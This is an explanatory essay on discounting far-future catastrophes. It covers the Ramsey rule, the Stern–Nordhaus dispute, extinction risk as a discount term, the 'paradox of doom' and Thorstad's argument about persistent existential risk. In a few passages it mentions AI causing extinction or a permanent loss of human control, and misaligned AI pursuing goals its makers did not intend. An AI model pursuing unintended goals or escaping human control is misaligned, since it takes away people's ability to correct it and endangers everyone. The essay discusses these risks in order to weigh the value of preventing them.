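# Discounting far-future catastrophic AI risk, and whether economic growth lowers the rate

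## What a discount rate does to a distant catastrophe

A discount rate is the percentage by which a decision-maker reduces the value of a future benefit or loss for each year of delay, after adjusting for inflation. Governments use one when a project costs money now and brings benefits later, such as a flood wall or a vaccine stockpile. The same calculation affects how much to spend today to prevent a disaster generations away. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley include disasters caused by artificial intelligence among such disasters, along with nuclear wars and pandemics.

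At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a loss of 1,000 units 200 years from now counts as about 1 unit today. At 2% it counts as 19, and at 0.1% as 819. The loss is divided by (1 + r) for every year of delay, where r is the annual rate, so a loss t years away keeps the fraction 1/(1 + r)^t of its value, called the discount factor. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives 3.5% as the UK's rate for short-term proposals, and Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change for the British government uses 0.1% as the yearly allowance for human extinction.

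What a loss of 1,000 units counts for today:

| Rate per year | In 20 years | In 100 years | In 200 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 980 | 905 | 819 | 607 |
| 1.5% | 742 | 226 | 51 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 673 | 138 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 3.5% | 503 | 32 | 1 | 0.00003 |

The highest and lowest of these rates give present values that differ by a factor of two for harm 20 years away, about 800 for harm 200 years away, and about 18 million for harm 500 years away. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that at 1% a year, damage that begins in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts as less bad than a single year of the same damage now.

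### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build the rate up from a formula they call the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, derives it from one large sum, which adds up people's welfare from now on:

V = the sum, over all years t, of D(t) × N(t) × u(c(t))

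Here c(t) is consumption per person in year t, which includes what people buy and things such as clean air that an analyst can price. The welfare a person gets from that consumption is u(c). N(t) is the number of people alive that year, and D(t) is the weight the planner gives to that year's welfare.

The rule answers a small question about this large sum: how much is one extra unit of consumption in year t worth, compared with one extra unit now? (If N people share the unit, each gets 1/N of it, so the headcount cancels and population growth does not appear in the answer.)

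An extra pound is worth less to someone who already consumes more. £100 buys a student a fortnight's food, but twenty years later the same person, now a surgeon, may not notice it. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (which the UK Treasury writes as μ), measures how quickly this worth falls as consumption rises. The worth of an extra pound is proportional to c^(−η), where c is the person's consumption. When consumption doubles, an extra pound does half as much good if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

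The growth rate, g, is the yearly rise in consumption per person. A household that spends £30,000 this year and £30,600 next year, after inflation, has a g of 2%. When consumption grows at g, the good done by an extra pound falls by roughly η × g each year, only because the pound goes to someone richer. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, and with an η of 1 an extra pound then does half as much good as it does today.

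Two further deductions apply to welfare itself. Pure time preference, δ, discounts welfare only because it comes later. Someone who would rather have a toothache next March than an equally painful one this March, all else equal, has a positive δ. The hazard rate, h, is the yearly probability that civilisation ends, leaving nobody to benefit. Similarly, someone who doesn't mind waiting still values a voucher for next year's dinner a little less if the restaurant might close before then.

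What remains is multiplication. Over t years growth leaves a fraction e^(−ηgt) of an extra unit's worth, time preference leaves e^(−δt), and the chance that anyone survives to enjoy it is e^(−ht). The product is e^(−(δ + h + ηg)t), and the rate at which it shrinks is

r = δ + h + ηg

Notation varies between authors, which causes confusion. Greaves writes r = δ + ηg, with no separate term for extinction, and enters 0.1% under δ for Stern. Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that this 0.1% is entirely an allowance for human extinction and includes no impatience. They add that only background risk belongs in the rate, a restriction that matters a good deal for AI. A risk that the decision itself would change has to be counted in full as lost welfare. Otherwise a policy that made extinction more likely would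 also raise the discount rate, making the future it endangered seem less valuable.

In the best-known dispute over discounting, Greaves reports that Stern used an h of 0.1%, growth of 1.3% and an η of 1, for a discount rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used a δ of 1%, growth of 2% and an η of 2, for a rate of 5%. At those rates, a loss of 1,000 units in 200 years has a present value of 62 for Stern and 0.06 for Nordhaus, a ratio of about a thousand. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to the difference in their discount rates. The growth term accounts for most of each rate, at 1.3 of Stern's 1.4 percentage points and 4 of Nordhaus's 5.

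### Losing consumption and losing people

The full r is the consumption discount rate, which applies to small future gains or losses of goods and income. Removing the growth term leaves the welfare discount rate, δ + h, which applies directly to well-being. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes a similar distinction between two grounds for discounting. One is an ethical case for pure time preference. The other uses time as a proxy for economic growth, since later people will probably be richer and benefit less from each extra pound. He concludes that over the timescales of climate policy, a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for either consideration.

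As a first approximation, a disaster that destroys some income should therefore be discounted at the consumption rate. A disaster that ends lives should be discounted at the welfare rate, because a year of life does not lose its worth as incomes rise, and for outright extinction the growth term drops out. The British Treasury already makes this distinction for health, where it leaves out the growth term and discounts at 1.5%. At that rate, a thousand life-years lost 200 years from now count as 51. If they were discounted at 3.5%, like consumer goods, they would count as 1.

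The economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, whom the Treasury commissioned to review its rate, recommend a second method, which is to convert each future life-year into money at a price that rises as people grow richer, and then apply the full consumption rate (Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*). In their technical annexes, they show that the two methods agree when the price of a life-year grows at about ηg a year, which cancels the growth term in the rate. An analyst can therefore take growth out of the rate or put it into the price, but doing neither is a mistake, because it assumes that people twice as rich would pay no more to stay alive.

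Much of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus disappears when the loss is measured in welfare. Without the growth terms, their discount rates are 0.1% and 1% a year, so 1,000 units of welfare in 200 years count as 819 and 137 respectively. This reduces their disagreement from a thousandfold to sixfold. The remaining gap is still large, but it is only about δ and h, so nobody can settle it by forecasting the economy.

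Neither rate works well for very large losses. The Ramsey rule uses the slope of the welfare curve at one point, which is fine for a loss of 1% of consumption but misleading for a loss of 90%. If η is 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. Valuing every pound of a 90% loss the same as the first pound lost gives a fall in welfare of 0.9. The actual fall is ln 10, or about 2.3, more than two and a half times as much, because each pound lost reduces welfare more than the one before. The rule also takes the growth forecast as given, but a collapse would make that forecast false. For projects big enough to shift the whole path of the economy, Freeman and Groom write that "no discount rate, in the normal meaning of the term, exists", and they recommend calculating total welfare with and without the project.

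Extinction raises a further difficulty, which Greaves notes at the outset. The standard framework takes the population N(t) as given. Income losses reduce c but not N, so the framework can be used to value them without deciding what people's existence is worth. Extinction reduces N to zero. Whatever the values of δ, h, η and g, using the large sum to value that loss assumes that the world is better for containing more people with good lives, a view in population ethics that many philosophers and economists reject.

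### What "growth lowers the rate" could mean

People sometimes argue that the world will, or should, discount the future less as it gets richer. The formula shows why this claim needs to be separated into its parts before anyone looks for evidence.

On the plainest reading, faster economic growth raises rather than lowers the consumption discount rate, through the term ηg in the Ramsey rule. With an η of 1.25, a rise in growth from 1.5% to 3% adds nearly two percentage points. The level of consumption does not appear in the rule, so long as η is the same for rich and poor. A wealthy country whose economy has stopped growing therefore has a growth term of zero, while a poor one growing at 7% a year has a very high one. Rich countries may well have lower discount rates because they grow slowly, but a burst of new growth would raise them again.

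Wealth itself can lower the rate only by changing one of the other terms. It might lower δ if people become more patient as they get richer. Experiments and surveys can partly test this, but they mostly measure a person's willingness to wait for her own larger reward, and a patient saver need not care much about strangers in the twenty-third century. Wealth might also raise or lower h, because rich societies can afford vaccines and telescopes that watch for asteroids, but they also build technologies that could destroy them.

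A richer society may give up far more consumption than a poorer one to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction, because it has more to spend and its members would lose more by dying. This greater willingness to pay raises the monetary value of the loss without changing the discount rate. The two are easy to confuse because a larger loss and a lower discount rate both make prevention look more worthwhile.

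The last possibility is that uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate for distant years. If the economy might stagnate for a century, extra consumption could go to people who badly need it, which is a reason to discount it less. Freeman and Groom find support for such a decline in British consumption data going back to 1830, where it comes from uncertainty about which long-run growth regime the country will be in. A society can therefore have good reason to use a lower long-run rate without becoming richer or more patient.

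### Which AI catastrophes, and when

Three kinds of disaster are at issue. AI could cause human extinction. It could bring a permanent loss of control, in which people survive but can no longer steer or correct the systems that run their world. Or it could cause a large collapse, with many deaths and much lost output, from which humanity recovers. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* uses the term "existential catastrophe" for the irrevocable destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction fits this definition, as does a loss of control that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, but a recoverable collapse does not.

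These disasters change different terms in the large sum. Ord models extinction as the population going to zero, and suggests that one could model other existential catastrophes as welfare per person going to zero. That seems too simple for some losses of control. If people stayed comfortable but powerless, welfare would fall by less, and how much less depends on what makes a life go well. A recoverable collapse temporarily lowers both population and welfare per person.

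The date of a catastrophe matters because its first deaths would come long before most of the centuries lost to it, and so would be discounted much less, as the table above shows. Forecasts often place dangerous AI years or a few decades away. For a disaster 20 years away, a welfare discount rate of 1.5% leaves about three-quarters of the weight of the immediate loss, and a rate of 3.5% leaves about half. Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in today's decisions. These figures support their argument for disasters this near, because the deaths of people alive today keep most of their weight at any common rate.

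The discount rate mainly affects how much weight the centuries after a catastrophe receive. Suppose that human welfare would otherwise have continued at today's level indefinitely, and that extinction comes in 20 years. At a welfare discount rate of 0.1%, the loss equals about 980 years of today's welfare, more than 800 of which come from the period beyond year 200. At 1.5%, it equals about 50 years, only about three of which come from that period. A recoverable collapse on the same date that halves welfare for 50 years would cause a loss equal to 24 years of today's welfare at the lower rate and 13 at the higher. Extinction is therefore about forty times as bad as the collapse at 0.1%, and about four times as bad at 1.5%. A planner might divide a fixed budget between the two dangers quite differently depending on the rate.

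Beard and Kaczmarek, who defend a positive δ, argue that it only slightly weakens the case for reducing existential risk. That is hard to accept as stated, because in the figures above, raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% removes about 95% of the measured loss. They also argue, more plausibly, that discounting weakens the case for marginally improving the far future even more than the case for preventing extinction, so preventing extinction still ranks above most other ways of helping later generations. The remaining loss, equal to 50 years of all human welfare, is also still enormous.

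All of this assumes that someone can estimate the catastrophe's probability. Freeman and Groom list catastrophic disruption from AI among the cases where that may be impossible, and they write that in such cases "discounting is toothless". They also warn that people have often used this argument when a probability was hard but possible to estimate, and they would allow it only in very limited cases.

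The discount rate makes no difference to one kind of choice about AI. Ord noticed this in a model by the economist Charles Jones and then generalised it. Suppose that developing a technology carries a single immediate risk of extinction, that humanity survives with probability s, and that survival multiplies welfare by k in every later year. If the future is worth V without the technology, the gamble is worth s × k × V and breaks even when s = 1/k. The discount rate and the size of the future population affect only V, which cancels, provided that the choice doesn't change later population or later extinction risks. Taken at face value, this result implies that a technology that made life ten times better would justify a 90% chance of extinction, which Ord finds "a little disconcerting". He replies that the choice is rarely between taking the gamble now and giving up the technology for good.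 Most people who worry about extinction from AI want to build it more slowly and carefully, which gives up some years of benefit for a better chance of survival. How many years of delay a given reduction in risk is worth does depend on how one discounts.

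## The view that only the chance of extinction justifies discounting welfare

Some philosophers and economists set pure time preference, δ, at zero. They hold that a year of good life is worth the same in 2830 as in 2030, and that the later year should count for less only because there may be nobody alive by then. The welfare discount rate, δ + h, then reduces to h, the yearly probability that civilisation ends. On this view, economic growth can change the welfare discount rate only by making extinction more or less likely.

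### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. He offered no further argument, but he worked out how much a nation should save if it gives the future equal weight. Under his rule, the amount it saves each year, multiplied by the worth of an extra pound, should equal the gap between its present satisfaction and the highest it could ever reach. With his illustrative figures, a family earning £500 a year should save about £300. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

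Ramsey's imaginary nation also lives for ever, and no disaster destroys its savings. He named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor he had left out. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, John Maynard Keynes suggested to Ramsey that future welfare should count for less in proportion to the chance that it never arrives, and Ramsey neither accepted nor disputed this. Beard and Kaczmarek also wonder whether Ramsey believed his own remark about discounting. In a piece published in 1931, he wrote that he viewed time in perspective, as he did space, and that the eventual death of everything had almost no present value.

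The philosopher Derek Parfit supplied the arguments that Ramsey had left out. His *Energy Policy and the Further Future* dealt with harms such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation, and he published a shortened version as *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981). He and the economist Tyler Cowen restated the case in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They ask the reader to imagine learning at twenty-one that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At a discount rate of 1%, one death counts as much as about 440 million deaths two thousand years later. An adviser to Cleopatra who used that rate would have had to treat the reader's death as trivial.

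Cowen and Parfit then consider the usual reasons for discounting one by one. Their general reply is that each reason concerns something that only roughly correlates with time, so a planner should count that thing directly.

Uncertainty is the most obvious candidate for a reason to discount future welfare, but a planner should account for it by multiplying each harm by its own probability. Although forecasts about distant years are often wrong, some distant harms are easy to predict. If a canister of radioactive waste is certain to rust through in three hundred years, the long delay doesn't make the leak any less likely.

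On this view, investment returns don't justify discounting welfare either. A town that expects a leak to injure people in the future could invest a small sum today and use the proceeds to compensate the victims. This makes compensation cheap in today's money, but the injuries are just as bad, and a town that never sets the money aside can't excuse itself by saying that it could have.

Later generations may also be richer, but that is a reason to discount their extra income, not their deaths, and it doesn't apply to those who are still poor. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that rich people living alongside the future poor could help them at less sacrifice than people today could, and so should provide most of the help. That is a reasonable point about who should pay for poverty relief in 2200, but it has little bearing on extinction, which would leave no rich people to provide the help.

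The economist Kenneth Arrow raised what is probably the most troublesome objection. Suppose that only the present generation can make a certain investment, and that each unit it gives up yields a tiny benefit every year for ever. Without discounting, the total benefit is infinite, so almost any sacrifice is worth making. Arrow thought this would put an unacceptable strain on the present generation. Parfit would limit how much any generation can be morally required to sacrifice, while still giving later welfare its full weight. A positive h also makes the total finite. If h is 0.1%, a benefit that continues for as long as humanity does is worth about 1,000 times its yearly amount, so the investment is worthwhile only if its yearly return is more than a thousandth of the amount invested. That test is easy to pass, so the demands on people today could still be very heavy.

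Another argument for discounting appeals to personal ties. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps a generation may likewise care more about its children than about its remote descendants. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen finds broad agreement among moral philosophers that pure time preference should be zero, but suggests that they may have reached it by neglecting reasons of this kind. Parfit had objected that such ties do not justify inflicting grave harm. Although a government may spend more on its own citizens' pensions than on foreigners', it may not move its nuclear tests to an ocean where only foreigners would die from the fallout. Beard and Kaczmarek report that Mogensen also accepts that the argument ultimately depends on distance in the family tree, which corresponds only loosely to distance in time.

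Beard and Kaczmarek's own argument starts from the fact that causes only run forward in time. They imagine two mine shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that miners can pass through only from A to B. Miners in A can help the injured in either shaft, while miners in B can help only those in B. If every miner gave equal concern to everyone they could reach, the injured in B would receive more care than the injured in A. They conclude that the miners in A should favour their own shaft and, by analogy, that people alive today should favour one another.

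The analogy works best for harms that later people could prevent for themselves. Engineers in 2150 can repair a dam that would otherwise fail in 2200, but if AI will kill everyone in 2045, only people alive before then can prevent it. The argument from personal ties is also much weaker when the catastrophe is near, since the victims would include today's children. A supporter of either argument could discount ordinary harms in the twenty-third century and still give nearly full weight to the deaths in an AI catastrophe twenty years away. That supporter would then disagree with Parfit mainly about the later generations who would never be born.

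### How a risk of extinction discounts welfare

With δ at zero, a planner weights each future year by the probability that humanity still exists then. If the yearly risk of extinction is always h, that probability is (1 − h)^t after t years.

The sum of these probabilities is the expected length of the future, about 1/h years. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives 1,000 years, and 1% a year gives 100. If each year of human life is equally good, these figures are also the value of the whole future, measured in years of present welfare.

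*Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that Stern's allowance of 0.1% a year leaves humanity only about a 90% chance of surviving a century. Beard and Kaczmarek add that if this were the true risk today, a person would be more likely to die in a human extinction than in a car crash. Stern assumed the figure, and nobody could have measured it because there is no record of past human extinctions.

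Toby Ord applies the same reasoning in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He drops the growth term and sets δ at zero, which leaves only the yearly risk of catastrophe, and stresses that this risk can change over time. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. For simplicity, the table below treats all of that risk as extinction and compares the expected future if the risk persists with the expected future if it falls.

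| Risk of extinction | Expected future, in years |
|---|---|
| 1% a year for ever | 100 |
| 0.1% a year for ever | 1,000 |
| 1 in 6 every century for ever | 550 |
| 1 in 6 this century, then 0.01% a year | 8,400 |
| 1 in 6 this century, then 0.001% a year | 83,400 |

The last three rows have the same risk this century, but the expected future is about 150 times as long in the last of them as in the first. Extending this century's risk indefinitely therefore means making a very strong assumption about the distant future. A doctor would make a similar mistake if she assumed that a patient would face the risk of dying in an operation again every week for the rest of his life. The assumption makes no difference for a flood defence that will last fifty years, but it may decide the answer for a policy that affects whether humanity survives.

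### Why h cannot be fixed when a policy changes it

Suppose a government is considering a programme to make AI safer. Without the programme, the risk of extinction is 1% a year for the next twenty years and 0.1% a year afterwards. The programme would halve the risk during those twenty years and change nothing else.

The programme makes survival more likely but does not improve any year in which people survive. An analyst who takes h from the baseline and uses the same discount rate with and without the programme holds the probability of survival fixed, and so will find that the programme has no benefit.

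The correct method is to add up expected welfare with and without the programme, using the risks that apply in each case. The programme raises humanity's chance of surviving the twenty years from 82% to 90%, and the expected length of its future from about 837 years to about 924. The programme is therefore worth about 87 years of humanity's present welfare.

An analyst could also correctly include the programme's effect on the risk for twenty years but wrongly assume that a risk of 1% a year continues for ever afterwards. This error would cut the programme's estimated value by almost nine-tenths, to about nine and a half years. Ignoring the programme's effect on h would remove the whole benefit.

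Because only background risk belongs in the rate, the same risk from AI may count towards h for one project but not for another. A flood wall does not affect whether AI destroys civilisation, so its planner should include the AI risk in h, along with the risks from asteroids and nuclear war. The planner of an AI safety programme should leave out any part of the AI risk that the programme would change.

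Parfit would include all of these probabilities in the forecast of each policy's outcomes rather than in the discount rate. Beard and Kaczmarek consider the difference largely terminological, since the arithmetic gives the same result. They prefer to keep background risk in the rate, partly because it accumulates from year to year, and partly because people may not know the true probability and may want to allow for more or less risk than their best guess. The choice hardly matters for ordinary projects, but for AI safety Parfit's method makes mistakes less likely, because an analyst who has to write down the probability of survival under each policy is unlikely to forget that the policy changes it.

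### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that acknowledging extinction risk can make people less willing to prevent it. They begin with a person who has no pure time preference but may die in any year, either on her own, with probability m, or because humanity becomes extinct, with probability h. If she cares only about herself, the cause of her death doesn't matter to her, and she multiplies the value of future welfare by (1 − h)(1 − m) for each year it is delayed.

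Next they suppose that she cares about her whole family line, or dynasty, and that children are born at a yearly rate b. Births now offset individual deaths, but they can't offset extinction. If a grandmother dies before the orchard she planted bears fruit, her grandchildren can still eat the apples. In a family of constant size, births and deaths cancel and the yearly discount factor is 1 − h. A planner who cares about society as a whole arrives at the same factor in the long run.

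They also consider the "selfish gene" view, under which the value of descendants depends on how much of a person's genome they carry. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, so births offset only part of the loss from deaths. A number α between zero and one measures how much of the gain from births still counts.

The table shows their discount factors and the yearly rates that follow from two levels of extinction risk. It assumes a constant population, an m of 0.8% (Beard and Kaczmarek's figure for the human mortality rate in 2021), and an α of one half (chosen only for illustration).

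| Whose welfare counts | Yearly discount factor | With a constant population | Rate if h is 0.1% | Rate if h is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | (1 − h)(1 − m) | (1 − h)(1 − m) | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| A dynasty | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − h | 0.1% | 1% |
| A genetic lineage | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | (1 − h)(1 − m)^(1 − α) | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Society, in the long run | (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − h | 0.1% | 1% |

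A rise in h adds about the same amount to every rate, however much people care about their descendants. The risk that matters in the model is the one people believe they face. Growiec and Prettner conclude that believing AI had made extinction more likely would make people more impatient, and that they would invest less in the future, including in measures to prevent extinction. Accepting the danger gives people less reason to care about the years that action would save, though those who deny it see no need to act at all.

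The first half of this argument is sound. A person who expects the world to end soon has less reason to pay into a pension, and a government has less reason to plant oaks. The model cannot establish the second half, because it treats the extinction risk h as a constant that nobody can change. This is the same circularity as before, since the paper uses a rate with a fixed h to judge projects meant to lower h.

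Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for an intervention that people believe will reduce the risk. A government would fund an AI safety programme only if it expected the programme to reduce the risk, so the exception covers nearly every case in which the paradox is supposed to matter. They compare learning about extinction risk with learning that one has a terminal illness. A terminally ill patient may well stop saving for retirement, but she would probably still want a drug that might cure her.

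Adding prevention to the model shows when the paradox holds. Let W be the value of the future if each year is worth 1 and the annual risk is always h. This year is worth 1, and there is a 1 − h chance of surviving to next year, when the future is again worth W. So W = 1 + (1 − h)W, which gives W = 1/h. A project that lowers only this year's risk, by x, raises the chance of surviving to next year by x, so it is worth x/h.

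A project that cuts this year's risk by 0.05 percentage points is worth half a year of human welfare in a world where the risk is 0.1% a year, but only a twentieth of a year where it is 1%. In this case Growiec and Prettner are right, because the more dangerous world has less future to save. However, a project that halves this year's risk is worth half a year in both worlds. The incentive is therefore weaker in the more dangerous world only if the same budget removes less than ten times as many percentage points there. It might remove more than that, because a large and neglected danger may have cheap remedies that a small one no longer has.

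The result changes again if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk will be 0.1% a year from next year onwards, whatever it is this year, so the future beyond this year is worth about 1,000 years of human welfare. Halving a 1% risk this year is then worth five years of welfare and halving a 0.1% risk is worth half a year, so the greater danger gives ten times as much reason to act.

The effect on behaviour may also be small. The model leaves out every source of impatience except death, but Growiec and Prettner report that economists usually set the discount rate in macroeconomic models at about 5% a year. Adding one percentage point to 5% matters much less than adding it to 0.1%. The argument is purely theoretical, and without evidence about how people respond to news of extinction risk, it cannot explain why governments spend so little on prevention.

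The mechanism does apply where one danger reduces the value of preparing for another. If AI poses an extinction risk of 1% a year for fifty years, humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving that period. A defence against supervolcanoes that would not be ready until then therefore loses about 40% of its value. Taking AI risk seriously can weaken the case for preventing later catastrophes in this way, though it strengthens the case for preventing one caused by AI.

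### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a more careful argument, which takes into account that people can reduce the risk. He argues that if existential risk is high and stays high, reducing it is not overwhelmingly more important than anything else. Harris (2023) explains the argument in *Summary*, written for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford.

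He starts from a model in which every century that humanity survives is worth v and every century carries the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20% a century, this century has an expected value of 0.8v, the next 0.64v, and so on, for a total of 4v. Removing this century's risk would make this century worth the full v and the centuries after it worth 4v, for a total of 5v. At a risk of 2% a century, removing this century's risk raises the total from 49v to 50v, which is the same gain of v.

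A higher risk means an action can save humanity from a larger danger now, but it also means humanity will probably not last long afterwards. These two effects cancel, so halving the risk this century is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. An action that reduced the risk by one trillionth would be worth only a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

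A century of value is still an enormous amount, equal to a hundred years of welfare for everyone on Earth. An AI programme that removed a tenth of this century's risk would be worth ten years of that welfare. Thorstad accepts that existential risk deserves attention alongside other global priorities. His argument mainly challenges the view that survival should come above everything else. It does little to weaken Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on catastrophe prevention, because that case doesn't depend on a vast future.

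Thorstad tests whether the result depends on the model's simplifying assumptions. If the risk falls from 20% to 10% in every century from now on, the value of the future rises from 4v to 9v, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one. If each century is better than the one before, Harris reports that, at present estimates of the risk, a reduction of a tenth is worth between 0.5 and 4.5 times the value of the current century. Both gains are modest because, when the risk is high, humanity is unlikely to survive into most of the later centuries.

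The result does not hold if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which philosophers call the "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1% in every later century. If v is the value of one century, the future is worth 80v, and removing this century's risk raises that to 100v, a gain of 20v. If the later risk is 0.1% a century, the gain is 200v. Under these assumptions, a higher risk today makes prevention more valuable, because it does not change how much the future is worth if humanity survives this century.

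Thorstad thinks it unlikely that humanity is in such a period. He argues that reducing risk would be overwhelmingly valuable only if the dangerous period lasted fewer than fifty centuries and the risk afterwards stayed below 1% a century. He is unconvinced by three reasons for expecting this. Humanity might become wiser, but even perfect coordination within a country can leave a lot of danger, since some countries already contain 15% of the world's people. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but probably not against engineered diseases or misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as some growth models predict, but those models may be wrong about what causes the risk.

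He leaves AI itself to a footnote, which a commenter called Larks criticised below Harris's summary. Larks thinks that advanced AI is the main reason most people expect the danger to pass. A system that reliably did what people wanted could help them detect and stop other threats, so getting through the development of AI might make every later century safer. Another commenter, titotal, answered that nobody has shown that AI would permanently reduce all other risks to almost nothing. A third, Wei Dai, asked what could plausibly cause a risk of 10% a century for ever, since a civilisation that had discovered every important technology could build defences against the known dangers without fear of a new invention. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that some threat has no affordable defence.

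AI could also make the danger permanent. If people must keep control of systems far more capable than themselves, they could fail in any century, even if they succeeded in the one before. Thorstad's result depends more on whether the risk from AI is temporary or permanent than on its exact size this century.

Even a small chance that the risk will fall can matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it falls from 20% to 0.1% a century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 21 centuries on average, 20 of which come from the less likely case. To keep the expected gain close to one century, Thorstad would have to be almost certain that the risk will never fall very far, and his three objections do not justify that much confidence. But the calculation makes the value of acting today depend on a small probability of an extremely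 long and safe future, and the evidence for that probability is weak.

The dispute matters most to people who set δ at or close to zero. At a welfare discount rate of 1.5% a year, more than three-quarters of the value of a steady future lies in the next hundred years, so the risk in later centuries makes little difference to what prevention is worth today.

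## The view that the rate should follow people's choices and market returns

Many economists set δ above zero, usually based on how people save and invest. Savers want interest in return for waiting, and companies turn down projects that earn less than investors could get elsewhere. On this view, a planner who gives every future year equal weight is imposing an ethical opinion on people who show little sign of sharing it.

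### Reading the rate from the market

Nordhaus (2006) argued that Stern's case for deep and immediate cuts in emissions depended on a near-zero discount rate and would not hold under assumptions consistent with the marketplace. In his example, reproduced in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost the world 0.01% of its output every year from 2200. Stern's assumptions would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove the wrinkle today, which Nordhaus thought absurd.

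With an η of 1, losing 0.01% of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount however rich people are. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, all the years after 2200 together count as much as about 820 years today. The wrinkle then costs about 8% of one year's consumption if the population stays constant, and 15% if it nearly doubles. With Nordhaus's values it costs about a thousandth of 1%. Most people would probably side with Nordhaus here, but the example is persuasive because the yearly loss is so small that hardly anyone in 2200 would notice it. Someone who refused to pay to prevent the wrinkle might still pay a great deal to prevent extinction.

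To get δ from the market, an economist runs the Ramsey rule backwards. If capital earns 5% a year, growth is 2% and η is 2, that leaves 1% for δ and h together. The trouble is that the market return fixes only the total. Each row of this table fits the same 5% return and 2% growth:

| η | What remains for δ + h | Present value of 1,000 units of welfare lost in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3 |
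| 1.5 | 2% | 19 |
| 2 | 1% | 137 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 1,000 |

The value of a small loss of income is the same in all four rows, but the value of a loss of welfare varies by a factor of about 370. Market data alone therefore cannot supply a rate for extinction. An economist also needs separate evidence on η, and *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports that its values in earlier discussions range from 0.5 to 4.

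The choice of return also matters. With growth of 2%, Stern's method gives a rate of 2.1%, or 4.6% after adding 2.5% inflation. Crooked Timber's *Close to zero* (2006) pointed out that ten-year US government bonds were then paying 4.44%, so Stern's rate was slightly above the market rate. Drupp and colleagues cite an average real return on government bonds worldwide of 1.8% a year between 1900 and 2016. If growth is 1.6%, a return of 1.8% leaves only 0.2% for δ and h when η is 1, and a negative amount when η is above about 1.1. Shares have earned much more, but part of their return is a reward for bearing risk, which is a poor measure of how much people mind waiting.

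Michl (2008), in *Discounting Nordhaus*, uses classical growth theory to object to basing the discount rate on people's choices and market returns. He draws partly on the Cambridge theorem, which holds that the return on capital depends on how much the owners of capital save, not on how much workers save. If that is right, market returns are weak evidence of how most people weigh the future.

### What the money could have earned

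A second argument for market rates, which does not depend on anyone's impatience, is that they identify projects that would leave later people worse off than investing the money would. Suppose that a town can spend £1 million on a sea wall that will prevent £10 million of damage in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 2%, the benefit is worth £1.38 million today, which is more than the wall costs. But if the town could invest the money at 4%, its descendants would have £50 million, enough to repair the damage five times over. At a discount rate of 4%, the benefit is worth only £198,000 today, which is less than the wall costs.

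Freeman and Groom show what can go wrong when a government's discount rate is well below the market's. They imagine a ten-year bond that pays £2 every six months and then repays £100, when investors require a return of about 5%. Its market price is £92.21, but discounted at the UK government's 3.5%, its payments are worth £104.45. The government would appear to create £12.24 of value by buying back its own debt. By the same reasoning, they add, the government should nationalise every private industry.

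They therefore use market returns to check the Ramsey rule. Nobody can observe the correct rate for social welfare, and every estimate of δ, η and g contains errors. Bond yields are also imperfect estimates of that rate, but their errors come partly from different sources, so combining the two may give a more accurate estimate than either alone.

As with the town and its leaking waste, the argument fails if nobody sets the money aside. Listing the fund as one of the options and comparing its results with the wall's would be clearer, and would also show how likely the money is to last.

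### Why a fund cannot compensate for extinction

The argument fails for extinction because a fund can compensate only people who exist. Suppose that spending £10 billion on AI safety today would lower the chance of extinction in 2046 by one in a thousand. Invested at 5% instead, the money would grow to £26.5 billion by then. This would make people slightly richer if humanity survived, but if humanity went extinct, which the safety spending was meant to prevent, nobody would be left to receive the money.

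A defender of the fund might reply that it compensates people for bearing the risk, whether or not the disaster happens. But £26.5 billion shared among eight billion people is about £3.30 each. Few people would accept that in exchange for an extra one-in-a-thousand chance that they and everyone they know will die, and the later generations who would never exist if it happened could not agree to the exchange.

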